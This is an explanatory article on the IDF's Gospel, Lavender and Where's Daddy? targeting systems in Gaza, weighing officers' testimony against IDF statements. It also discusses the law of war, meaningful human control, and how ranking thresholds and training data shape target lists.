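# Israel's Lavender and Gospel targeting systems and the argument that they were "autonomous in all but name"

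## How a military target is chosen, and the terms of the debate

Gospel and Lavender are data systems that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) has used in its intelligence work on the Gaza Strip. Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other physical objects as possible military targets, while Lavender deals with people. Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to journalists say that Lavender scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that officers approved its proposals in seconds early in the war that began in October 2023. The IDF calls Lavender a database and says that trained analysts identify every target and commanders decide every strike. Critics who believe the officers argue that when people approve proposals this quickly, the software in effect chooses the targets, which makes the systems autonomous in all but name. Others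 reply that software that only recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon, even if people use it badly.

### The witnesses and the institutions

The war followed the attack of 7 October 2023 on southern Israel, in which Hamas and allied militants killed more than 1,100 people and abducted more than 240. In the first 35 days the IDF, by its own count, struck 15,000 targets in Gaza, roughly 430 a day. Those targets had to be found and checked, and the debate is over how much of each task people actually did.

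Most of the public evidence on that point comes from one reporting partnership, between +972 Magazine, an Israeli outlet that UPI (2024) describes as left-leaning, and its sister publication, Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (+972 Magazine, November 2023) described Gospel, drawing on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) followed in April with testimony from six intelligence officers, all of whom had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. The partners also shared the accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so its coverage probably relies on the same witnesses, although a second newsroom made its own judgement of them.

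The IDF's Intelligence Directorate writes the standing procedure for all intelligence officers on when a person or object counts as a target. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an analysis on an international-law blog, cites the newspapers' sources as claiming that Unit 8200, the military's cyber-intelligence organisation, sets Lavender's classifiers, the rules it uses to sort people. According to Abraham, the unit's commander published a book under a pen name in 2021 that complained of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. The Targets Administrative Division, which dates from 2019, has hundreds of officers and soldiers whose job is to produce targets faster with the help of AI.

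The fullest official reply is a statement by the IDF (2024), first published in June of that year and updated since. It mostly sets out what the procedure requires, what it forbids and who must sign. The six officers describe what was done in practice, chiefly in the first weeks of the war. The two accounts therefore contradict each other less often than it first seems, because people can ignore a strict procedure, and six officers cannot speak for the whole military. No outsider has publicly reported inspecting either system. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, concludes that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF gives full access to its systems. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) reviews the public record and warns that the accounts it summarises could not be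 independently verified.

### From data to strike

Most targeting work happens long before a pilot takes off. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of it. Military manuals differ in how they divide the process. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condenses several manuals' versions into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and choosing the means of attack, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. In practice, the phases overlap, and staff may return to earlier ones.

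The IDF's description is more detailed. Suppose the military suspects a man in Gaza City of belonging to Hamas's armed wing, and he lives with his family in an apartment building.

The process starts with collecting data from intercepted communications, satellite and aerial images, informants, captured documents and open sources. The IDF says Lavender and Gospel work only on intelligence that analysts have already gathered, assessed and categorised.

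The next step is **nomination**, a proposal to attack a particular person or object, made before anyone has decided to do so. Gospel is used at this stage to propose buildings. According to the officers, Lavender is used here to propose people, and it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Human Rights Watch (2024) likewise describes Lavender as rating people so that the military can label them as targets. The IDF says that Lavender organises and cross-references information already on file about members of armed groups, and that it is not a list of people whom the military may attack. If that is right, Lavender belongs to the data stage and a human analyst makes the nomination. Some nominations end up in a target bank, a stock of targets that a military researches and approves before fighting starts, while others arise during the war.

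An intelligence analyst carries out the **verification**. The Directorate's procedure requires the analyst to examine the basis of a Gospel suggestion independently, go back to the sources behind it, and consult any other relevant material. Under the procedure, neither a Gospel suggestion nor a man's presence in Lavender is enough on its own. For **approval**, the finding goes to an authorised intelligence officer, who does not decide whether to strike.

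Abraham's sources describe a much less thorough check. One spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person Lavender had marked was male. It is unclear which of the IDF's steps this was, because the witnesses were intelligence officers and the IDF says that intelligence officers do not approve strikes. The source may have meant the intelligence approval, or the steps may have merged in those weeks. The difference matters because a hurried check is less alarming if a careful one follows it.

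**Strike planning** turns an approved target into an attack. Planners decide which weapon to use, when to strike and how much harm to people nearby to accept. They estimate the expected civilian deaths, a figure known by the Hebrew military abbreviation NAZA. Five sources told +972 Magazine that this number appears in the target file for a private home. One said that a general directive of "Collateral Damage 5" authorised strikes on every target with five or fewer predicted civilian deaths. This conflicts with the IDF's statement that its procedures require an individual assessment for each strike and do not permit strikes by category. Under such a directive, someone would still have to estimate the deaths for each target, but the decision that followed would be largely fixed in advance.

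The **decision** belongs to an operational commander, who is supposed to weigh the intelligence together with operational, policy, humanitarian and legal considerations.

A building can be struck at any time, but striking a man requires knowing where he is. Where's Daddy? is a tool that reportedly uses mobile-phone location data to alert officers when a tracked person comes home. Blanchard and Bruun place it in the mission phase, well after Gospel and Lavender are used. It greatly affects the civilian toll, because a man at home at night is usually with his family. The IDF's statement covers only Gospel and Lavender. Neither the IDF nor the officers describe any of the three tools as firing a weapon.

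**Assessment** is the last stage, when a military could learn that it had hit the wrong person or missed the right one. On 10 October 2023, an Israeli strike on an apartment building in Gaza City's Sheikh Radwan neighbourhood killed 40 people, according to +972 Magazine. Amnesty International found that a Hamas member lived on an upper floor but was out at the time. An accurate file on him would not have prevented this result, whatever first led the IDF to the building.

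### Three rules of the law of war

The IDF told the Guardian that it directs strikes only at military targets and operatives, and that it follows the rules of proportionality and precautions. Those rules, together with the rule of distinction, appear in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Israel has not joined the protocol, but the core rules also bind states as customary law.

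*Distinction* requires an attacker to separate fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the first group. The Intelligence Directorate's procedure follows the usual legal wording. A person is a lawful target if he is a member of an organised armed group or directly participates in hostilities. An object is a lawful target if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action. Under the protocol, an attacker must treat a person as a civilian when there is doubt. This presumption is hard to apply to a score that expresses a likelihood, because someone has to decide how much doubt is enough to treat the person as a civilian.

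*Proportionality* allows attacks that may kill civilians, but forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The rule sets no numerical limit, and how much harm is excessive depends on who the target is. A security official who took part in earlier operations told +972 Magazine that, in those operations, a strike on a house expected to kill five civilians would be approved only if a senior Hamas commander was known to live there. Striking the same house to kill a junior operative, a low-ranking member of the armed wing, would bring a smaller military advantage for the same expected civilian harm.

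The rule on *precautions in attack* covers the work done before a strike. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Of the three rules, this one applies most directly to a 20-second check. Because the duty to verify is limited to what is "feasible", the argument will tend to focus on how much checking officers could have done with the time and staff they had, and on who decided how much time they had.

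An attack has to satisfy all three. Even if Lavender never made a mistake, strikes based on its output could still be disproportionate, and a careful estimate of civilian deaths does not protect a man who has been misidentified as a target.

### Loops, weapons and decision support

Writers on military AI often describe the human role by its place in a loop. A human *in* the loop must act before the system can use force. A human *on* the loop supervises a system that acts by itself, and can stop it. With the human *out of* the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene. Israel's written procedure puts at least three people in the loop: the analyst, the intelligence officer and the commander. But Nadibaidze and colleagues point out that a person's place in the loop does not guarantee the quality of their involvement.

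An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention, though official definitions differ. It need not use AI, and some classifications include landmines. An *AI decision-support system* is software that analyses data and recommends or ranks options for a human decision-maker, but does not itself release a weapon. Nadibaidze and colleagues sort such systems into three overlapping types: descriptive (collecting and organising past data), predictive, and prescriptive (prescribing a course of action). Much of the factual dispute over Lavender can be described in these terms. A database is descriptive, a score for likely membership of Hamas is predictive, and a list that officers treat as an order is prescriptive, even if its designers did not intend it to be.

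An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack him unless something intervenes. Blanchard and Bruun observe that the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The case for treating the two technologies differently therefore depends on that person catching mistakes.

They also doubt that the line between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons is fixed. The American Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. The same equipment can therefore fit either category, depending on its settings and its crew's orders. At worst, they write, militaries may use decision-support systems as "de facto" autonomous weapons, with operators passively approving their recommendations. They mention Gospel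 as a system that could be used this way without well-designed controls, even if a human keeps formal authority. They are warning about a risk, and they rely on the same press reports as everyone else.

Critics usually argue against such an outcome by invoking *meaningful human control*, which requires that people have enough information, time and authority to make the decision to use force their own. *Cursory approval*, meaning sign-off that is too brief or too poorly informed to check whether a nomination is correct, falls short of this standard.

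The officers' accounts of the 20 seconds are largely about orders and pressure to produce targets, rather than *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. They told Abraham that the army had given sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require anyone to examine the raw intelligence behind them. A source from the Targets Administrative Division told +972 Magazine that superiors judged the staff by how many targets they produced. Better training might help officers who trust a machine too much, but it would do little if their orders make checking optional and their superiors judge them by output.

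## Israeli targeting before October 2023

Militaries keep target banks because they can use up targets faster than they can find them. In December 2024 The Washington Post published an investigation of Israel's military AI, based on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. They said Unit 8200 had long kept a target bank listing exact coordinates for Hamas and Hezbollah infrastructure and for individual people, down to a particular tunnel or floor of an apartment building. Entries went out of date, so analysts had to update them continuously.

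In Ynet's *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says* (2023), Aviv Kochavi, who had recently retired as the IDF's chief of staff, said the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. If that is roughly right, a seven-week war like the one in 2014 would use up a year's targets at one strike a day. At the pace of the first weeks after 7 October 2023, which was about 430 targets a day, ten years' worth would last little more than a day. The Washington Post's sources say the target bank did run low that autumn.

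Analysts could not refill the target bank during the fighting either. In *The Human-Machine Team* (2021), Brigadier General Y.S., writing under a pen name, explained that militaries prepared most of their targets before a war, but the enemy moved once it started. Striking a particular new target at the right moment therefore became a special operation that took a lot of resources. He thought that no number of extra staff could produce enough targets per day. But how many targets are enough depends on how much a military wants to bomb, and the bank ran short relative to a pace of strikes that commanders chose.

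### How officers approved a person as a target

According to Abraham's sources, before the war the IDF used the term "human target" only for a senior operative. Under the rules of the military's International Law Department, the air force could kill such a man in his home even if civilians were present. The sources considered this especially brutal because his family often died with him, and they said that officers therefore marked these targets very carefully.

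In this research, called "incrimination", an officer had to cross-check the evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, find out where he lived and how he communicated, and finally confirm in real time that he was at home. The list contained only a few dozen names, so intelligence staff could work through them one by one.

Three of The Washington Post's sources said that before a target entered the bank, analysts had to confirm their findings with at least two independent sources. Five said that a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the proposal. The newspaper's sources date Lavender to 2020, and two of them said that until the war began, its predictions had to be backed by two pieces of human-derived intelligence. Abraham's sources likewise describe it as only an auxiliary tool before the war. The IDF's current account of target identification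 mentions an analyst and an intelligence officer but no lawyer. The lawyer's check may have moved to a later stage, or the account may omit it.

Sources disagree about how many civilian deaths Israeli rules allowed before October 2023. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, told The Washington Post that in 2014 the limit was one civilian for a high-level militant. A security official who described earlier operations to +972 Magazine gave the example of a house with five civilians, and another +972 source said dozens of deaths were permitted in an attack on a senior official. They may have had different operations or ranks in mind. But all three were talking about senior targets, and +972's sources say the military allowed no civilian deaths when it assassinated low-ranking militants.

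Israel's earlier wars in Gaza were also destructive, even though the targeting procedure was slower. According to figures cited by +972 Magazine, 20 families in Gaza lost ten or more members in 2014. In the last four days of that war, Israel also bombed four large buildings, three of them residential, and the security establishment said it wanted to show Gaza's residents that nothing was immune. One source who took part in earlier offensives said his superiors asked for high-rises with half a floor that could be attributed to Hamas, which he understood to be an excuse for causing destruction. People found and approved those targets. Long human research helps prevent mistaken identity, but it offers little protection when the people doing it are looking for a pretext to strike.

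### The targets directorate and *The Human-Machine Team*

The IDF responded to the shortage by setting up an organisation solely to produce targets. In a speech in late 2022, covered in JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month as it did in a year’*, Kochavi said that the Intelligence Directorate had established its Targets Center in March 2019. This is probably the same body as the Targets Administrative Division, since English names for it vary. Kochavi said that the centre had needed almost no new sensors. It connected the IDF's existing sensors to AI, so most of the gain came from combining information previously held separately.

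Unit 8200 had been experimenting with data science for more than seven years when Yossi Sariel took command of it in February 2021. He championed reorganising intelligence work into what commanders called "AI factories", housed in a targets centre at the Nevatim airbase in southern Israel. A former military official told The Washington Post that the old target bank had taken years to build, and described the thinking behind the new approach: "what happens if you trained AI to imitate the work of the targeting officer?"

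Sariel wrote *The Human-Machine Team* under the name Brigadier General Y.S. during a sabbatical that began in 2019 at the National Defense University in Washington. Five sources in Unit 8200 confirmed to Abraham that their commander was the author. Israel Hayom's *Unit 8200 commander announces resignation* (September 2024) recalled that the Guardian then published his name, after what it called a significant security breach. An attentive reader could have made the connection earlier from *How Artificial Intelligence Is Transforming Israeli Intelligence Collection* (Siman-Tov, 2022), which attributed to the unit's commander a remark about machines and big data that begins with the same words as a sentence in the book's opening pages.

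The book's main military example is Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. Brigadier General Y.S. writes that it has more than 100,000 rockets and tens of thousands of launchers hidden in towns and villages. He asks the reader to imagine an army that has 80,000 relevant targets before the war and creates 1,500 more every day during it. The army would also know whether enemy fighters were manning each launcher and when it could attack without harming civilians. He calls targets with this information "targets in context". Preparing 80,000 of them by hand would take thousands of investigators several years, and within weeks or months nobody would know which ones were still relevant.

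He blames several bottlenecks. People have to find new targets and decide whether to approve them, and someone must process the data and get the results to the forces that fire. His remedy is a team of investigators and machine-learning software, which he says can "blast the bottleneck wide open". He insists that the decisions would be mutual and not the machine's, and that the team would help monitor ethical issues. Abraham also reads the book as leaving the decision to attack with a human.

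This part of the argument is vague on its most important point, which is how software would speed up the approval of targets. Software could speed up the search for targets by reading far more data than any analyst can. But an officer might approve targets faster either because the software presents the evidence better or because he looks at less of it. Both would relieve the bottleneck, and Y.S. does not say which he means when he makes this argument.

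### The operation of May 2021

The new system had its first large test in Operation Guardian of the Walls, an 11-day war against Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in May 2021. The IDF says it first used Gospel operationally that year. In a later lecture, a Unit 8200 officer said that data science had helped the IDF hit 450 targets in the operation, which would be nine years' worth at the old rate of 50 a year.

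IDF representatives called the operation "the first AI war" and said that no earlier operation had used AI so broadly. Nadibaidze and colleagues point out that they meant decision support, not AI in weapons. The phrase was also good publicity. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, whom Israeli military intelligence briefed in 2021, told The Washington Post that it was all the senior commanders wanted to talk about. A former senior officer quoted by The Jerusalem Post has since used the same phrase for the war that began in October 2023, so it probably shouldn't carry much weight as a description of either.

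There are also reasons to doubt how much time the software saved. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* argues that commanders would probably want several human sources to cross-check a suggestion before they confirmed a strike. The cross-checking would occupy many of the directorate's analysts and offset at least some of the efficiency gained.

### Fifty targets a year and 100 a day

The best-known figures for the operation come from Kochavi's interview with Ynet. He said that once the IDF activated "this machine", meaning the targeting directorate with its AI, it generated 100 new targets a day, whereas the IDF used to produce 50 a year in Gaza. He said Israel attacked 50 percent of the new targets.

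Kochavi was counting nominations, or at most approved targets, not strikes. He spoke of "actionable targets", a term that does not specify how much checking an analyst had already done. The 50 percent does not measure how often people rejected a nomination. Commanders may have left the other half alone because a reviewer found a mistake, too many civilians were nearby, or the war ended first. At 100 a day, 11 days would yield at most 1,100 targets and about 550 attacks, which is reasonably close to the lecture's figure of 450. The two claims are therefore compatible, although both come from the military.

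Kochavi claimed the daily rate only for a short war, so it doesn't support an annual figure of 36,500 targets, or 730 times the old output. In those 11 days the IDF could point its sensors and staff at one small territory, and an enemy that is launching rockets gives away positions it would hide in peacetime. The old figure covers whole years, most of which were much quieter. Some of the increase may also be due to extra staff and not to AI, because the directorate had hundreds of officers and soldiers by then and Kochavi didn't say how many people had produced the earlier 50 a year.

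A speech he gave a few months earlier implies a much smaller number. According to JNS, he said that the IDF now produced a year's worth of targets in "a month or two, depending on the arena", which is six to 12 times faster. If that applied to Gaza, 50 targets a year would become 300 to 600, around 60 to 120 times fewer than 36,500. The speech also covered Syria and Lebanon, where the old rate may have been quite different, so it does not establish the figure for Gaza. It is still probably the better guide to what the directorate achieved outside a war. Neither figure measures how many of the targets were correct.

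If 100 members of the directorate spent eight hours a day checking nominations, they could handle 100 targets a day and give each one eight hours of work, so the analysts would not have had to rush. The pressure would have been greater on the senior officers and lawyers who had to validate each target under the pre-war procedure. They saw about one target a week from Gaza when there were 50 a year. At 100 a day, the IDF needed many more officers and lawyers, or they had to validate each target much faster.

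### Speed, approval and accuracy

Israeli commanders were open about wanting more targets faster. Kochavi presented the directorate's output as an achievement. In a book he wrote on sabbatical and published under a pen name, Sariel had named human approval as one of the things holding production back. The book is not official doctrine, and he wrote it with a war with Hezbollah in mind. It matters mainly because Kochavi then appointed him, in the summer of 2020, to lead the unit that would build tools for producing targets. Two of The Washington Post's sources say that intelligence leaders under Sariel believed machine learning could dramatically speed up the whole painstaking process, including confirming findings and getting targets validated.

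So the people in charge saw human review as a burden, which is far from planning to abolish it. Misztal remembers that the military used his 2021 briefing to emphasise its rigorous systems for checking targeting recommendations.

Some officers had doubts about those checks long before October 2023. An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but two former senior officials told The Washington Post that the reports reaching senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. One of them was not sure that even the person preparing the report knew. A commander who does not know that a finding came from an algorithm cannot give it the extra scrutiny it may need. An internal audit had found that one language-processing tool was less accurate than a human officer.

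The IDF says it uses the tools to improve accuracy, because they give analysts more relevant and up-to-date information and reduce the risk of error. It told The Washington Post that compiling information more effectively makes the process more accurate. This is a good argument, and Sariel's book also makes it. If a target file is several months old, a launcher may have moved and a family may be living in the building, so updating files quickly can prevent some terrible mistakes.

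In the speech reported by JNS, Kochavi gave the example of a strike on a seven-storey building in a crowded city on Israel's northern front. Intelligence had identified the floor where the ammunition was stored, and he said the building stayed standing and no noncombatants were hurt. Such strikes happened every two or three weeks, sometimes weekly, which left plenty of time to prepare each one. Faster analysis can make targeting more accurate in these conditions, because people can use the time they save to check each target. If their superiors want them to use it to find more targets, each target gets no more scrutiny than before and may well get less.

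## How Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy? are reported to work

How much checking a nomination needs depends on how the software produced it. No technical documentation for Gospel, Lavender or Where's Daddy? is public, so outsiders have to infer how the systems work from officers' testimony, a lecture by a Unit 8200 officer, Sariel's book and the IDF's short descriptions.

### Gospel

According to a Washington Post investigation, soldiers use Gospel to query the IDF's vast store of data, known in the military as "the pool". The data include intercepted communications, satellite footage and social media material, and RUSI lists drone footage among the targeting directorate's sources. Hundreds of predictive algorithms process the data and produce the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military targets. An intelligence analyst vets these recommendations, and a senior officer adds the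 ones that pass to the target bank.

The IDF gives a fairly similar description, saying that Gospel combines data from separate datasets and suggests that the analyst research certain physical objects with "greater potential" of a link to an armed group. In the newspaper's account, the analyst receives a proposed target and accepts or rejects it, while in the IDF's account the analyst receives a lead and still has to do most of the research. Both accounts could describe the same output. The IDF's wording implies some kind of ranking, because the software has to compare objects to find those with greater potential.

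How Gospel makes the comparison is not public. Human Rights Watch thinks it probably uses the same learning method as Lavender, but concedes that it has less information about Gospel. It also found articles from 2020 and 2023 on the Israeli military's website that describe a very similar algorithm-based tool, and the 2023 article names the tool.

Drawing on media reports, Human Rights Watch lists four categories of Gospel target: military targets, underground targets such as tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Power targets are civilian structures, including high-rises. Current and former intelligence analysts say the military attacks them to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. One of Abraham's sources said the military toppled evacuated high-rises "just to cause destruction", which he considered less ethical than bombing the homes of junior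 operatives.

The categories require different things from the software. A tunnel or a launcher may leave physical traces that an algorithm can learn to recognise. A militant's home looks like any other, so Gospel can identify it only with information about who lives there. Opinio Juris summarises the newspapers' sources as saying that Gospel helped to track down "relatively junior" operatives in their family homes, so the usual division between Gospel as a system for buildings and Lavender as a system for people is probably too simple. For power targets, data might show that Hamas uses an office on one floor of a tower, but somebody had to decide that shocking civilians was a reason to bomb it.

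### Lavender and the Unit 8200 lecture

Abraham's sources say that Lavender analyses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rates almost all of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants. Developers feed it information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it identifies characteristics, or *features*, that these people share and searches for the same features in everyone else. People with a high enough rating become potential targets. Officers check their names and pass them on for tracking and strike planning. The IDF, by contrast, describes Lavender as a general-purpose database for analysts.

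The best evidence from the military itself is a lecture given at Tel Aviv University's AI Week in February 2023, eight months before the war. The speaker, an officer called Colonel Yoav, commanded Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. Abraham obtained footage of the talk and its slides, which describe a machine that learns the features of existing Hamas operatives from data about them and rates other Palestinians by how similar they are. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the colonel said, adding that people made the decisions in the end.

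Israeli outlets covered the lecture at the time, and nobody treated it as a scandal. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* reported his claim that the system had identified commanders of Hamas missile units during the May 2021 operation. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander* added that the targets included at least one missile squad commander and one man from an anti-tank missile unit, and that the new methods helped produce 200 new "target assets" in ten days. This figure is consistent with the 450 targets that a Unit 8200 officer credited to data science in the same operation, because the 450 were targets hit and may include some that were already in the target bank.

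Colonel Yoav had no reason to make the military look bad, and he could not have been responding to accusations about a war that had not started. But none of the published reports quotes him naming Lavender. Human Rights Watch believes he was describing either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. The Washington Post's sources date Lavender to 2020, which is consistent with him describing Lavender. Abraham writes that the military developed it to create human targets in the current war, which is less consistent with a lecture given before that war. The lecture shows that the IDF had a system that ranked people and applied a cut-off. That system was probably Lavender, but this has not been proven.

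### How software can learn from known members alone

Human Rights Watch identifies the method in the lecture as *positive-unlabelled learning*. Developers usually train a classifier on examples of each category. A spam filter, for instance, learns from emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate. An intelligence service has files on people it believes are militants (the positives), but it has not investigated and cleared everyone else, so the rest of the population is unlabelled, a mixture of civilians and militants it has not found.

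In an invented example, a town has 1,000 residents, 50 of whom belong to an armed group. The army has identified ten of the 50. Its developers choose two features: sharing a chat group with a known member, and changing phones every few months.

| Features a person has | Known members | Unlabelled residents | Hidden members among the unlabelled | Civilians among the unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
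| Both | 6 | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| One | 3 | 196 | 12 | 184 |
| Neither | 1 | 754 | 4 | 750 |

The army has only the known members and the unlabelled residents to work with. It doesn't know how the unlabelled residents divide into members and civilians.

1. For each row, the software calculates what share of the people are known members. The result is 6 out of 46 (13 percent) for people with both features, 3 out of 199 (1.5 percent) for people with one, and 1 out of 755 (0.1 percent) for people with neither.
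2. It ranks the unlabelled residents by these shares, so the 40 people with both features come first.
3. Officers choose a cut-off, and everyone above it goes on the list.

The shares in the first step are far too low to be probabilities of membership. If the hidden members are included, 65 percent of the people with both features belong to the group, 7.5 percent of those with one, and 0.7 percent of those with neither. Each true figure is five times the calculated one, because the army knew one member in five in every row. The ranking is therefore still correct, but the army could correct the numbers only if it knew how many members it had missed. For the same reason, a rating of 80 from Lavender does not necessarily mean an 80 percent chance that someone is a militant. The officers do not explain in their accounts how the software arrives at its scale.

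A real system would use many more features and a more complicated formula, but it would still assume that the known members are typical of the unknown ones. This assumption looks doubtful for Lavender. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. Its best files were therefore probably on senior men, and software trained on them may be much better at finding other commanders than foot soldiers.

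Human Rights Watch argues that the technique, when applied to a large population, relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". That seems too harsh a judgment of the method, because the ranking can be quite good if the known members are typical. The criticism is stronger when nobody has checked whether they are. Because the training data contain no confirmed civilians, the software alone cannot work out how many civilians it has flagged, so somebody has to investigate a sample of the results by hand.

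### Features, training data and the cut-off

The features that commentators most often attribute to Lavender come from Sariel's book rather than from the six officers. The book contains a short guide to building a "target machine", and its examples of features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses frequently. People choose the features at first, he writes, and over time the machine identifies more by itself. Abraham and Human Rights Watch both consider the machine in the book similar to Lavender, although Human Rights Watch adds that nobody without access to Lavender can fully know which data raise a person's score.

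Secondary reports have blurred this distinction. Fortune cites the publications' intelligence sources for the claim that the training data included photos, cellular information and social media connections. Abraham's article, however, quotes a nearly identical list from the book. The claim may well be true of Lavender, but the officers' testimony does not establish it.

Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, notes that Lavender's exact inputs are unknown, but infers from Colonel Yoav's lecture that they may also include facial recognition. This is possible, since the New York Times has reported an Israeli facial recognition programme in Gaza, but the lecture is weak evidence for it. Yoav described finding new people who resembled those on file, whereas facial recognition finds people whose faces are already on file.

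Testimony supports the claim that Lavender used phone data. The officers said it sometimes flagged people whose communication patterns resembled those of operatives, including police, civil defence workers and militants' relatives. They said it also flagged people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. The last two mistakes come from attaching one person's records to another, so better training examples would not prevent them.

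*NAZA*, a September 2026 documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor, added testimony from interviews with 24 anonymous Israeli insiders. One interviewee says that Lavender identifies Hamas members by their cellphone behaviour and attributed 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to them, according to The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave*. Abraham's 2024 article reported a figure of 37,000 people. The two figures are compatible if many people had more than one phone, or if the interviewee was describing a different cut-off. The newspaper criticises the film for presenting such claims without independent verification. Abraham also worked on both the film and the original article, and they may share some sources, so the film is only modest corroboration.

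If Lavender used changes of phone and address as features, the war made them much less informative. On 13 October 2023 the IDF ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south. A civilian who obeyed had a new address, and one of Abraham's sources said Palestinians change phones "all the time" in war. Software trained on peacetime behaviour would have raised the ratings of many of these civilians unless someone had adjusted it. It is not publicly known whether anyone did.

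**The cut-off** turns a ranking into a list. As RUSI explains, models of this kind give the likelihood of a match rather than a yes or no, so a person has to decide what likelihood is enough. In the invented town, a cut-off that required both features would flag 24 hidden members and 16 civilians. If officers lowered it to include everyone with at least one feature, they would flag 36 hidden members and 200 civilians. That change would add 12 members and 184 civilians to the list without any change to the software or data.

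B. said that officers attacked at a lower threshold on days when Lavender didn't produce enough targets. At its peak, he said, the system marked 37,000 people as potential targets. Another source said that operatives were normally over 17 but that this "was not a condition", and that Lavender marked some minors.

**The training data** can shift the ranking itself. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. He said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants, and civil defence workers. If the army in the example adds ten civil defence workers to its known members, and each has one of the two features, the share of known members in that row rises from 3 out of 199 (1.5 percent) to 13 out of 199 (6.5 percent). The other 186 people in the row now score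 more than four times as high, and 174 of them are civilians whose behaviour has not changed.

B. also remembers civil defence workers and police officers appearing on the lists, but he blames periods when the military defined a Hamas operative more broadly and used a lower cut-off. Both explanations may be right, but they call for different remedies. Officers can raise a cut-off immediately, while mislabelled training data affect the system until someone removes them and retrains it. The IDF says that it regularly updates Lavender and verifies its data, which would help with an outdated phone number but not with a definition that was too broad.

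### Where's Daddy?

Abraham's sources said the army's surveillance systems could automatically link individuals in Gaza to a family house. Officers then copied names from the target lists into Where's Daddy? and other tracking programs, which followed thousands of people at once. When a listed man entered his house, the program automatically alerted a targeting officer, who marked the house for bombing. One source said he had added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks was falling.

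The IDF's statement does not cover this tool. Human Rights Watch says it confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm further technical details. The Times of Israel reports in *IDF rejects testimonies in Israeli-made documentary about AI-powered killing in Gaza* that the IDF, responding to the documentary *NAZA*, said only human personnel select and approve strikes. The IDF's claim could be true even if the tool's alerts were fully automatic.

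Reuters' *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* reports that officers described an AI-assisted system using data from thousands of hacked phones. They said the words "daddy's home", picked up on a child's phone, would be enough to trigger an airstrike. Anews' *Oscar-winning directors NAZA reveals secret Israeli military systems behind Gaza killings* (2026) recounts that officers also listened to targets talking with their wives and children, sometimes until shortly before an attack. The Times of Israel complains that the film never makes clear whether Where's Daddy? is a system or a protocol. The name may refer to a whole practice of waiting for men to come home, whether by tracking their location or by eavesdropping.

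An alert can be out of date by the time of the strike, because an officer first has to mark the house, somebody has to consider the expected civilian deaths, and an aircraft has to reach the target. B. recalled that the air force would come at 5 a.m. and bomb all the houses that officers had marked. If a man's phone reached home at 11 p.m., he had six hours to leave again. The pre-war procedure required officers to confirm in real time that the target was at home. Abraham found that on several occasions in this war they did not, and that the man was sometimes out when the bomb fell.

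One of his sources, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), said this had happened to him "many times" and that the result was a family killed "for no reason". An interviewee in *NAZA* describes a night of strikes on several Hamas company commanders that killed their families while the commanders were out fighting. The alerts in such cases may have been accurate when the officer received them. A second alert when the man left would help only if someone could still call off the strike.

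The system's other weakness is its reliance on phone locations. Human Rights Watch explains that militaries usually locate phones by triangulating between cell towers or gaining access to a phone's GPS data, and argues that neither method is accurate enough by itself for a precision attack. In Gaza, damage to the network and the lack of electricity made tower data even less reliable. Even a perfect phone location may not be the target's location, because people lose phones, swap them and lend them to relatives.

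According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose when an operative gave his phone to a son, an older brother or a random man, who was then bombed at home with his family. The phone's call history can give the new user an operative's rating, and its location can then lead the air force to his house. Officers described a brief check in which they listened for a male voice. This would catch a phone passed to a wife but not one passed to a brother.

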